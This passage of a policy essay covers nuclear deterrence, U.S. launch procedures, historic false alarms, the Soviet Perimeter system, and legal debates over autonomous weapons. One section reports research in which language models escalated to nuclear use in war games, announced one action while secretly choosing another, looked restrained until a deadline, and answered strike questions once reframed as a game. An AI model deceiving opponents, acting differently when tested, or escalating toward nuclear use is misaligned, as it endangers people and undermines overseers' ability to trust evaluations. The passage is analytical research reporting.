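|---|---|---|---|
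| Border town | 0%: 1 | 2%: −1.0 | 0.5%: 0.5 |
| Half the province | 0%: 4 | 5%: −1.2 | 1%: 3.0 |
| Whole province | 50%: −45 | 20%: −12 | 5%: 4.5 |

Under the clear promise, the attacker takes half the province. Under the vague threat, a cautious attacker takes nothing, but a bold one takes the whole province. The clear promise would restrain the bold attacker better, because even a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear response makes taking the whole province worth −1, while taking half is still worth 4.

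Now suppose the defender loses 10 points if it gives up the whole province and 50 if there is a nuclear war. Without a promise, it would give up the province. If breaking its clear promise would also lose it 45 points in reputation, giving up the province would lose it 55 points in total, so it would fire. The promise makes the threat believable, but if the attacker crosses the line by mistake, both sides end up far worse off than if the defender had made no promise.

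If the penalty for breaking the vague threat is only 15 points, the penalty for accepting the loss is 25 and the defender does not fire. An attacker who knew these numbers would ignore the threat. A vague threat therefore deters only if the attacker is unsure what the defender would choose, or fears that events could get out of control. Schelling called the second possibility a "threat that leaves something to chance".

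### The case for no first use and sole purpose

Advocates of no first use would have states use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack and rely on conventional forces against any other. They argue that few enemies believe a threat to answer a conventional attack with a suicidal nuclear strike, and that the threat is dangerous in a crisis because an enemy who expects a nuclear strike has a reason to fire first. Schelling's work supports drawing the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. He observed that both sides can recognise "no nuclears" as a limit without negotiating, whereas a limit of a few small weapons raises questions about how many, how large and where.

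In the example, a no-first-use pledge would remove the nuclear risk from all three attacks. Suppose the defender's army had a 70 per cent chance of defeating any of them, and the attacker would lose 10 points if defeated. Trying to seize the whole province would then have an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and the smaller attacks would be worth even less, so the attacker would not invade. If the army's chance were only 30 per cent, trying to seize the whole province would be worth +4 and the attacker would invade. The case for the pledge is therefore good for a country whose conventional forces can protect what it cares about, but much weaker for one that expects to lose a conventional war or has promised to defend an exposed ally. The 2018 review rejects no first use partly to reassure allies, some of which could build their own nuclear weapons if they lost confidence in American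 protection.

Under a looser policy, called sole purpose, a government would declare that it keeps nuclear weapons only to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. A leader convinced that a nuclear attack was minutes away might fire first and still claim to have kept to that purpose. President Joe Biden's 2022 review included the goal of moving towards such a declaration, but the United States never made one, and its present officials have returned to the 2018 policy.

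China wants nuclear-armed states to negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：核武器用不得 核战争打不得* (2026). A treaty would make it more politically damaging for a state to break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the parties would still be relying on a promise unless they also accepted limits that inspectors could check, such as storing warheads away from missiles. Separate storage would slow a surprise attack, though a government that feared one might refuse to store its own weapons that way.

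### What the law permits

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, which does not bind states, found by eleven votes to three that there was no universal ban. All the judges agreed that any use must comply with the law of war. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

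The judges split seven to seven on the central paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. In it, the Court found that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of war, but that it could not decide definitively about an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph did so because they thought the law allowed no exception.

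Some governments had argued that a state could lawfully use a small nuclear weapon to destroy, for example, warships far out at sea. The Court said it had no basis for judging this claim because no state had specified the precise circumstances that would justify such use. It also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

In 2020, Russia's condition for using nuclear weapons against a conventional attack was a threat to the "very existence of the state", which closely resembled the case the Court left undecided. The 2024 condition is broader because it includes critical threats to territorial integrity, which need not endanger the state's survival. The United States and France use the term "vital interests", which can also cover much less than survival. A government that relied on these broader conditions would have to show that the particular strike satisfied distinction and proportionality.

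The United States says that its nuclear plans already comply with the law of war, as its 2024 employment report requires. *Creeds and Contestation* (Dill and Sagan, 2025) used declassified documents and interviews with nine former officials to study what this commitment had changed. In 1963 the United States aimed 533 warheads at urban industry and government targets in the Soviet bloc, and planners expected the attacks to destroy 30 per cent of the population and 150 cities. The Pentagon has since renounced deliberate attacks on civilian populations. Strategic Command brought lawyers into its planning in the 1990s and again in a review of targets between 2011 and 2013. Dill and Sagan found that involving lawyers made planners more concerned about civilian harm and narrowed the list of industrial targets.

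Dill and Sagan also found that American officials interpret the law unusually loosely. The officials count an enemy government's means of political control as military objectives, and they accept civilian deaths as a secondary purpose of a strike. Dill and Sagan would rule out both and would include long-term effects in the proportionality calculation. These changes could make some targets unlawful, but they would not settle how many deaths are excessive. Officers disagree about that even for a single conventional strike.

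Many of the former officials feared that stricter legal limits would weaken deterrence. Dill and Sagan argue that enemies may instead find a threat more believable if it is clearly lawful. This is plausible where an enemy expects officers to refuse an illegal order. Lawfulness matters less if the enemy mainly doubts that a president would risk American cities to defend an ally, because a lawful strike could provoke the same retaliation as an unlawful one.

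## How a nuclear launch is decided and how far it is automated

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Nearly every other step, from detecting an incoming missile to turning the launch keys, follows a procedure written in advance. The president has the least time to decide under launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the missiles land.

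### The minutes after a warning

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, and later campaigned to change the system. In the table, NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step | What governs it |
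|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot rocket plumes and send the data to warning centres | Automatic |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | A fixed deadline and scale; the teams judge |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference | Procedure |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one | Prepared options; the commander's judgement |
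| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and computers update the predicted targets | Automatic; the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The president's judgement |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity with a code | Procedure |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order to the launch crews | Procedure |
| 20–22 | Crews check the codes, then aim and unlock the missiles | Procedure |
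| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Automatic sequence |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | |

If the president took 12 minutes to decide instead of seven, American missiles would still be leaving their silos when Russian warheads landed. The president may also decide before the radars have confirmed an attack, since the deliberation starts at minute 10 and confirmation may not come until minute 15.

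The Congressional Research Service says missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about half the time, and cites estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair (2018) warns in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the briefing could shrink to 30 seconds. He adds that in exercises and real incidents, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

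The options are in a book that a military aide carries in a briefcase. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that planners simplified the book after President Jimmy Carter complained that it was too complicated for a quick decision. A former aide compared the shorter version to a breakfast menu. Lawyers review the options beforehand. A president can ask for a different option, but in a crisis the planners could design only a small new strike.

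### What the procedures check

The president's code is on a card known as the biscuit. Once the code matches, the war room broadcasts an order of about 150 characters. The order contains other codes, which the launch crews compare with those in a locked safe. The crews can tell from a match that the order is authentic, but not whether an attack is under way or whether the president has chosen well.

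Several people must act together to fire nuclear weapons. On a submarine, four officers take part. The Air Force groups Minuteman missiles in squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers. Both members of a crew must turn their keys at the same time to cast a vote, and two votes launch the missiles. On Knight-Boyle's figures, the launch would go ahead even if all six officers in three crews refused, but four officers in four different crews could stop it. These rules strongly protect against a launch by a rogue officer but provide almost no protection against a mistaken order from the president.

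Nobody else has to agree to the president's order. General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. Blair objected that the order goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, so a general who tried to countermand it would almost certainly be too late.

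No rule requires a president to consult advisers before ordering a nuclear launch. Two former officials, including General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that a president could not start a nuclear war on a whim. Advisers have more time to argue if no attack is under way, but they can persuade the president only if they are consulted.

When there is warning of an attack, the worry is that the president has too little freedom to decide. Blair described everyone below the president as following a prepared script, driven by checklists and the expectation of a quick order to retaliate. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who called the system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

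Defenders of the system reply, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, that the United States has forces that would survive an attack and that no rule requires the president to launch. The rules do leave the president free to refuse, but in practice the president has very little time to decide and almost no information except what the warning system supplies. Blair wanted to remove the deadline by giving up the silo-based missiles and relying on submarines, which can wait months for an order. Supporters of the present posture think having both prompt and delayed options deters an attacker better.

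### Authority given in advance

Presidential control began as a way to prevent nuclear use. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote that the Army was not to drop another atomic bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". President Harry Truman later said that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one.

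President Dwight Eisenhower loosened that control because communications were slow and the United States had almost no early warning. In 1956 he let air-defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try. In 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

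From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance came close to a fixed launch rule. They called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had played no part in the attack. President Lyndon Johnson revised the orders in October 1968 on the unanimous advice of the officials he met. Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992. Until 1997, submarine crews were still technically able to fire without a code from outside.

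Britain deals differently with the possible loss of its leaders. A new prime minister writes four letters by hand, one for the commander of each missile submarine. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may order the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. The prime minister chooses between these options without knowing who will attack or why. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

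India's published policy gives the decision to a council chaired by the prime minister. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces comes closest to a fixed rule. If an attack endangers the system that commands the country's nuclear weapons, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made beforehand. The law does not specify how much danger would trigger the strike or whether a machine would carry out the plan.

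### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. The system entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Blair, the interviews in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems.

According to these accounts, three conditions had to hold:

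authority passes to the duty officers = leaders have activated the system AND contact with the high command is lost AND sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory

The sensors measured signs such as light, radiation and ground shock. If all three conditions held, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast firing orders to the missiles below.

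Hoffman found that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it, although the system is often described as a doomsday machine. The machine checked whether the conditions held, and the officers made the final decision. It is less clear how free they were to refuse, because they would have been cut off from everyone, with evidence that their country was under nuclear attack, and they had been trained to launch.

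Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway can wait to see whether a warning is real. The requirement for actual explosions supports his argument, since a computer fault can much more easily produce a false missile on a screen than false signs of a blast at many separate sensors. But Perimeter could not deter an American attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership, because the Soviet Union kept the system secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

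### Three false alarms and four launch rules

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because someone had fed a test scenario into the live warning system. Within a minute, officers at other command centres noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A conference of officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, before anyone needed to involve the president. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum filed with Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*.

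Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off by then. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft.

Brown told Carter that new limits on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a different fault caused another false alarm, and the screens showed an apparently random and changing number of missiles for about 30 minutes. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traced the problem to a worn-out, coin-sized circuit in one component of NORAD's computer system. Engineers changed the program to recognise the error. The new code did not immediately catch a similar error on 6 June, and some bomber crews started their engines,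 according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not launch anything himself, but his report would go to people who could. He reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had not detected anything. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

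The table shows what four fixed rules would have done in each case.

| Launch rule | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch if the warning system shows any attack | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Launch if it shows at least 100 missiles | Launch | Possible launch, because the number kept changing | No launch |
| Launch only if satellites and radars both detect an attack | No launch | No launch | No launch |
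| Launch only after nuclear explosions on home territory | No launch | No launch | No launch |

The rule that requires both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack would have given the right answer every time, and the American officers reached that answer largely by making the same check. A written rule can therefore be a good reason not to launch, but it works only if it uses data directly from each sensor. In 1979 and 1980, the computers that processed and distributed the warnings were faulty, and a rule that used their output would have treated a false alarm as a real attack.

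The rule also has to allow time for the radars to report. Petrov's satellites reported the missiles several minutes before any radar could have detected them. A government determined to fire before the radars could report would have to use one of the first two rules.

Petrov judged well, but some of his reasons were weak as general guidance, since an enemy might well begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. He later said that he had been far from certain. A different officer with the same screen and instructions might have reported an attack.

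### When two sensors fail together

The American warning system compares data from infrared satellites and ground radars. The two work on different physical principles, so the same object or event should rarely cause a false alarm in both. In October 1979, for example, a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. An infrared satellite would not have reported the object as a missile, because it detects the heat of rocket plumes.

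Suppose that satellites and radars each report a false attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that one in 50 of these false reports has a cause that affects both, such as a fault in the computer that combines their data. The daily chance of a double false alarm is then

0.001 × 0.02 + (0.001 × 0.98)² ≈ 0.000021

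That is about once in 130 years. If each sensor's own errors were ten times rarer, the interval would grow only to about 137 years, because nearly all double alarms come from the shared cause.

The shared cause also makes a double alarm weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that both sensors would detect it. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, a double alarm is about as likely to be real as false. With the shared cause, the chance that it is real falls to about 1 in 22.

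In a severe crisis, officers might reasonably put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. The same double alarm would then be about 98 per cent likely to be real, and they would have far less reason to look for a fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical in 1979. The good outcome in 1979 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

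### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models would behave if leaders consulted them or let them decide. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models.

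In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from its announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

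| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or raised their alert level in 95 per cent of the games, but this figure does not measure how often they used nuclear weapons. Each model played 14 sides, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, while both of GPT-5.2's cases resulted from simulated accidents after it had already chosen extreme actions. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

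GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. Opponents had learned to expect restraint from it, and some predicted restraint just before it struck. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

These results are poor evidence of how often a real crisis would end in nuclear use. The models played a game with a winner, and no people played the same game for comparison. Real leaders also have advisers, voters and families. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful, because it shows that a model can look cautious in one test and behave very differently under a deadline. A decision to launch under warning of attack must be made within a few minutes.

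*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision to launch a nuclear strike. Nine models played a country competing with a rival for a resource, and only the prompt's language varied. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is therefore weak evidence of what it will recommend when software presents the choice in another form. The game is far from a real crisis, since only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins outright. It leaves out the fear of retaliation, a main reason real leaders hold back.

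### Promises and laws on human control

In June 2022, Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. In its nuclear policy review that October, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France, but not Russia, also made a joint commitment in similar terms to the American one, in a paper for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

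On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers the decision but does not mention the information used to make it. None of these statements is a treaty or provides for inspection, and outsiders would find it very hard to check what software another country's command system runs.

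American law also places few limits on automation. The defence act of December 2024 declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The act set no penalty and banned no particular system.

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 is stricter and would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the text on 10 June 2026, but the full Senate has not passed it. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, partly because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. The House passed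 its own version on 22 July.

Staff from both chambers began negotiating a common text in September. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast no vote before December. The ban will become law only if the negotiators keep it, both chambers pass the common text, and President Donald Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

Even then, the ban would cover only the decision to launch or detonate. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Under the ban, software could still classify a rocket plume at minute 1, suggest the confidence rating at minute 4 and rank the options at minute 9, as long as the president formally made the decision. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when they have time to check it, and the president would have seven minutes.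 The 2022 promises would keep a person involved in the steps that inform the decision, but they don't specify what that person must be able to verify.

A ban on machine decisions also does not prevent people from following a fixed rule. The Furtherance orders would have complied with such a ban, since officers would have carried them out. A copy of Perimeter might also comply, as long as its duty officers kept the final decision.

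AI could make warning safer in some ways. A program that continuously compared every sensor might have spotted the 1979 mismatch in seconds, giving everyone else more time. But if the same program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, its errors can affect both, which makes two sensors little better than one. In 1979, officers spotted the problem within a minute partly because some sensor data reached them by direct paths that bypassed NORAD's computer. A rule requiring at least one such path for each type of sensor would be easy to write and to inspect, but no promise or law on AI and nuclear weapons contains one.

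## Whether law and morality require judgement at the moment of attack

Governments that promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons assume that a person ought to make the final decision to use them. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether law or morality already requires this for non-nuclear attacks. They argue largely about a hypothetical weapon that would comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. If a weapon would kill more civilians than soldiers would, an army has a strong reason not to use it, whether or not law or morality requires a person to make the final decision.

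### The duty to consider each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue from the rules that bind government officials:

1. An army that attacks people in a modern war exercises executive power over individuals.
2. Officials with such power must consider each case, so they may not bind their discretion completely in advance.
3. A preprogrammed weapon can only apply decisions that people made in advance.
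4. An army therefore may not leave the final decision to kill to such a weapon.

Most wars are now between a state and an armed group, often in a place whose own government can't protect the people living there. The attacking state decides those people's fate and may be the only authority able to protect them. The first premise therefore contradicts an older view of war, in which two nations fought and each treated the other's citizens as part of the enemy.

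Lieblich (2016) supports the second premise in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, relying partly on Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads it as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. Considering a person's individual case shows respect for that person, and decisions in a complicated world tend to get worse if nobody can adjust them. Lieblich also asks whether states would accept such weapons where their own citizens were at risk. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that a computer made alone.

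Administrative law allows more room for fixed rules than the argument implies. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a British case about grants for industrial equipment. The ministry refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25, and the company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges ruled against the company and let the ministry keep a firm rule as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, an army could use preset criteria if somebody could still respond to an unexpected fact. A weapon with a working radio link and an attentive operator might pass that test, but if the link failed, the operator could no longer respond.

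Whether the third premise holds depends on the technology. Lieblich thinks true discretion requires metacognition, the ability to examine one's own thinking, and he limits his conclusion to weapons that lack it. Current language models can flag an instruction that does not fit the situation, which makes the premise weaker than it was in 2016. But models small enough to run on a drone often fail to detect that a target is a hospital.

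Soldiers don't always exercise discretion either. The philosopher Joseph Raz analysed an order as a reason to act without weighing the case again, and soldiers generally have a legal duty to refuse only plainly unlawful orders. A gunner who fires at coordinates from headquarters hasn't considered the circumstances of the people he may hit. Lieblich replies that with shells and bullets, the time between the human decision and the impact is too short for much to change. He accepts that landmines may have the same fault as autonomous weapons, since they can stay active for years. On his account, then, how long the decision can't be changed matters more than whether the weapon contains a computer.

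### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 places the duty of precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make the necessary judgements themselves, in context. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, replies that the article requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. States have not agreed to add such a requirement. In his view, a weapon may do the analysis if it can do it well enough, and the legal standard should be the best possible application of the rules, even if no human could achieve it.

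Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, took a similar position in 2019. He saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" and regarded human control as one means of protecting civilians, not an end in itself.

The best reply to Jensen is that "those who plan or decide" are people. Trumbull (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the law of war imposes duties on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. Jensen also holds commanders responsible, so the remaining dispute is whether commanders can fulfil their duties by choosing a reliable machine or must assess each target themselves.

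The treaty's drafting history doesn't settle this. Swiss delegates objected that the phrase could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. According to the official commentary, most delegations nevertheless wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where junior officers may have to decide. The drafters clearly had human decision-makers in mind, but in the 1970s they had little reason to consider any other kind.

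Modern militaries already divide the analysis behind an attack among many people. Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. A targeting cell with a lawyer has approved the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the guidance system steers it. The pilot neither gathers intelligence nor does any legal analysis. If this attack is lawful, the law can't require the person who releases the weapon to make every judgement. But people did choose this particular target, and they would not have if a weapon had found it after launch.

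Jensen's reading also doesn't show that a machine can do the analysis. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a system learning to recognise proportionate attacks needs precisely labelled examples, and that vague legal terms make these almost impossible to supply. Military and legal experts disagree widely about how many deaths are excessive, so they would label the same attacks differently.

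The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. On a narrow reading, a commander could avoid this duty by sending a weapon that has no radio link and can't recognise civilians, because nothing would become apparent to anyone after launch. Jensen avoids that result by holding that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. A simple landmine could not meet this demanding condition.

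In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, Michael Schmitt (2013) argues that existing law is sufficient. He distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons that someone uses unlawfully, such as a rifle fired at a civilian. Some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but the lawfulness of most would depend on where and how people used them. Banning them all in advance would rule out any that might protect civilians better than existing weapons do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly argues that distinction regulates how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves.

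Schmitt's distinction is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it does not answer Lieblich's objection to one way of using them. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose these weapons but find it difficult to claim that the existing law of war prohibits them, so they look for a requirement of human control in its general principles and in human rights law.

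### The freedom not to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky begin with the undisputed point that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have fired, but he didn't feel like shooting a man who was "visibly a fellow-creature".

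Their argument has four steps:

1. The law of war leaves people free to spare a lawful target.
2. This freedom is part of the dignity of both the soldier and the person in danger, because neither one's fate is fixed in advance.
3. A weapon that attacks without human control removes the freedom at the last moment.
4. Its use therefore conflicts with human dignity and the humane purpose of the law, even if it obeys every specific rule.

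Compassion is not essential to this argument. A soldier might hold fire on a whim, and Shany and Shereshevsky would still value the choice.

The third premise is weaker than their warning that autonomous weapons could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. A commander can restrict a weapon to tanks in one valley and spare every soldier on foot. Arkin's governor held fire unless an order required the attack. Commanders can therefore still use the freedom the law gives them, although nobody can spare a particular man at the last second. Soldiers also have less of that freedom than the argument implies. International law doesn't oblige soldiers to fire at a lawful target, but their own army can order them to and punish them if they refuse.

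Mercy can also get people killed. Orwell thought the running man was probably carrying a message to an officer, and the message might have led to the deaths of Orwell's comrades. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the harm done by anger and stress in combat far outweighs the benefits of compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could override their objection, and that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken it. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider machines that might refuse unlawful orders and even orders that seemed immoral. Such a refusal might spare the running man, but people would still have programmed the restraint beforehand.

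Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend the objection to decision-support systems, because an officer asked to approve a proposed target can still refuse. They consider the formal ability to choose sufficient, even under heavy pressure to follow the machine. By that standard, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name has preserved the target's dignity. Their argument supports keeping a person in the loop but gives little guidance on how carefully that person must check the target.

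### Dignity and the person who dies

Other dignity arguments focus on the victim. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that taking a life is so serious that a human must "decide afresh" each time. He thought a machine treats its target as an object because it can't appreciate the value of the life it ends. The target also has not even a slim chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity.

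Heller replies that this view treats the machine too much like a person. He argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it and doesn't decide anything itself, so the people who determined what it would attack have decided to kill. He adds that the argument relies on a romantic picture of war in which most killing happens face to face. But someone killed by a shell fired from 20 kilometres away can't appeal to the gunner either.

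Heller is right that humans still make the decision to kill, but Heyns wanted them to decide about each case. A person who programs a weapon to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley has decided about a class of people. Nobody has considered whether a particular man with a rifle is a shepherd. Treating him only as a member of the class could wrong him even if the rule is accurate on average. It is hard to say how much that wrong should count if the weapon would kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers would. Lieblich recognises that this is awkward for anyone who objects to the weapons on principle.

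Shany and Shereshevsky also look to human rights law for a legal basis for the dignity argument. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee said that the right to life includes a life with dignity. It advised states not to use autonomous weapons unless they had established that doing so conformed with that right. Human rights law already covers privacy in war, which the law of war barely addresses, and Shany and Shereshevsky argue that it could cover dignity in the same way. They admit that states may not accept this, and the Committee left difficult questions unanswered.

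### Real soldiers as the standard of comparison

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary person who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on that reasoning. Decades of psychological research show how far people in danger fall short of this. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which puts the main human check before the weapon is used.

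The shootdown of the Iranian airliner in 1988 supports his description of people, because the crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data and misread it. But evidence that soldiers are bad at a task does not show that a machine is better at it. Certification also depends on people, who may test a weapon in conditions unlike the battlefield. Unlike soldiers under fire, though, they have time and can repeat a test. Certification is therefore a good way to find recurring faults, such as confusing a bus with a military lorry, but it is likely to miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

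Heller's criticism most weakens the claim that human judgement makes attacks more accurate. It does less damage to the arguments of Heyns and of Shany and Shereshevsky, which don't depend on accuracy. Heller finds a different objection more persuasive than theirs, namely that weapons which reduce casualties may make it easier for democracies to go to war.

### Who answers for the attack

Critics who argue from accountability hold that someone must answer for an unlawful killing. A machine has no criminal intent, and its commander may not have foreseen what it would do, so these critics conclude that armies should not use a weapon that can kill unlawfully without anyone being guilty.

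Trumbull, a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, would judge the human decision to deploy the weapon. The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law* summarises his test for cases without clear intent as whether that person acted recklessly. A commander who sends a weapon known to attack ambulances into a town can be guilty without intending to hit any particular ambulance. Courts normally compare a commander with reasonable commanders, but few commanders have experience with these weapons. Trumbull suggests that armies develop professional norms and rules of engagement to provide a standard.

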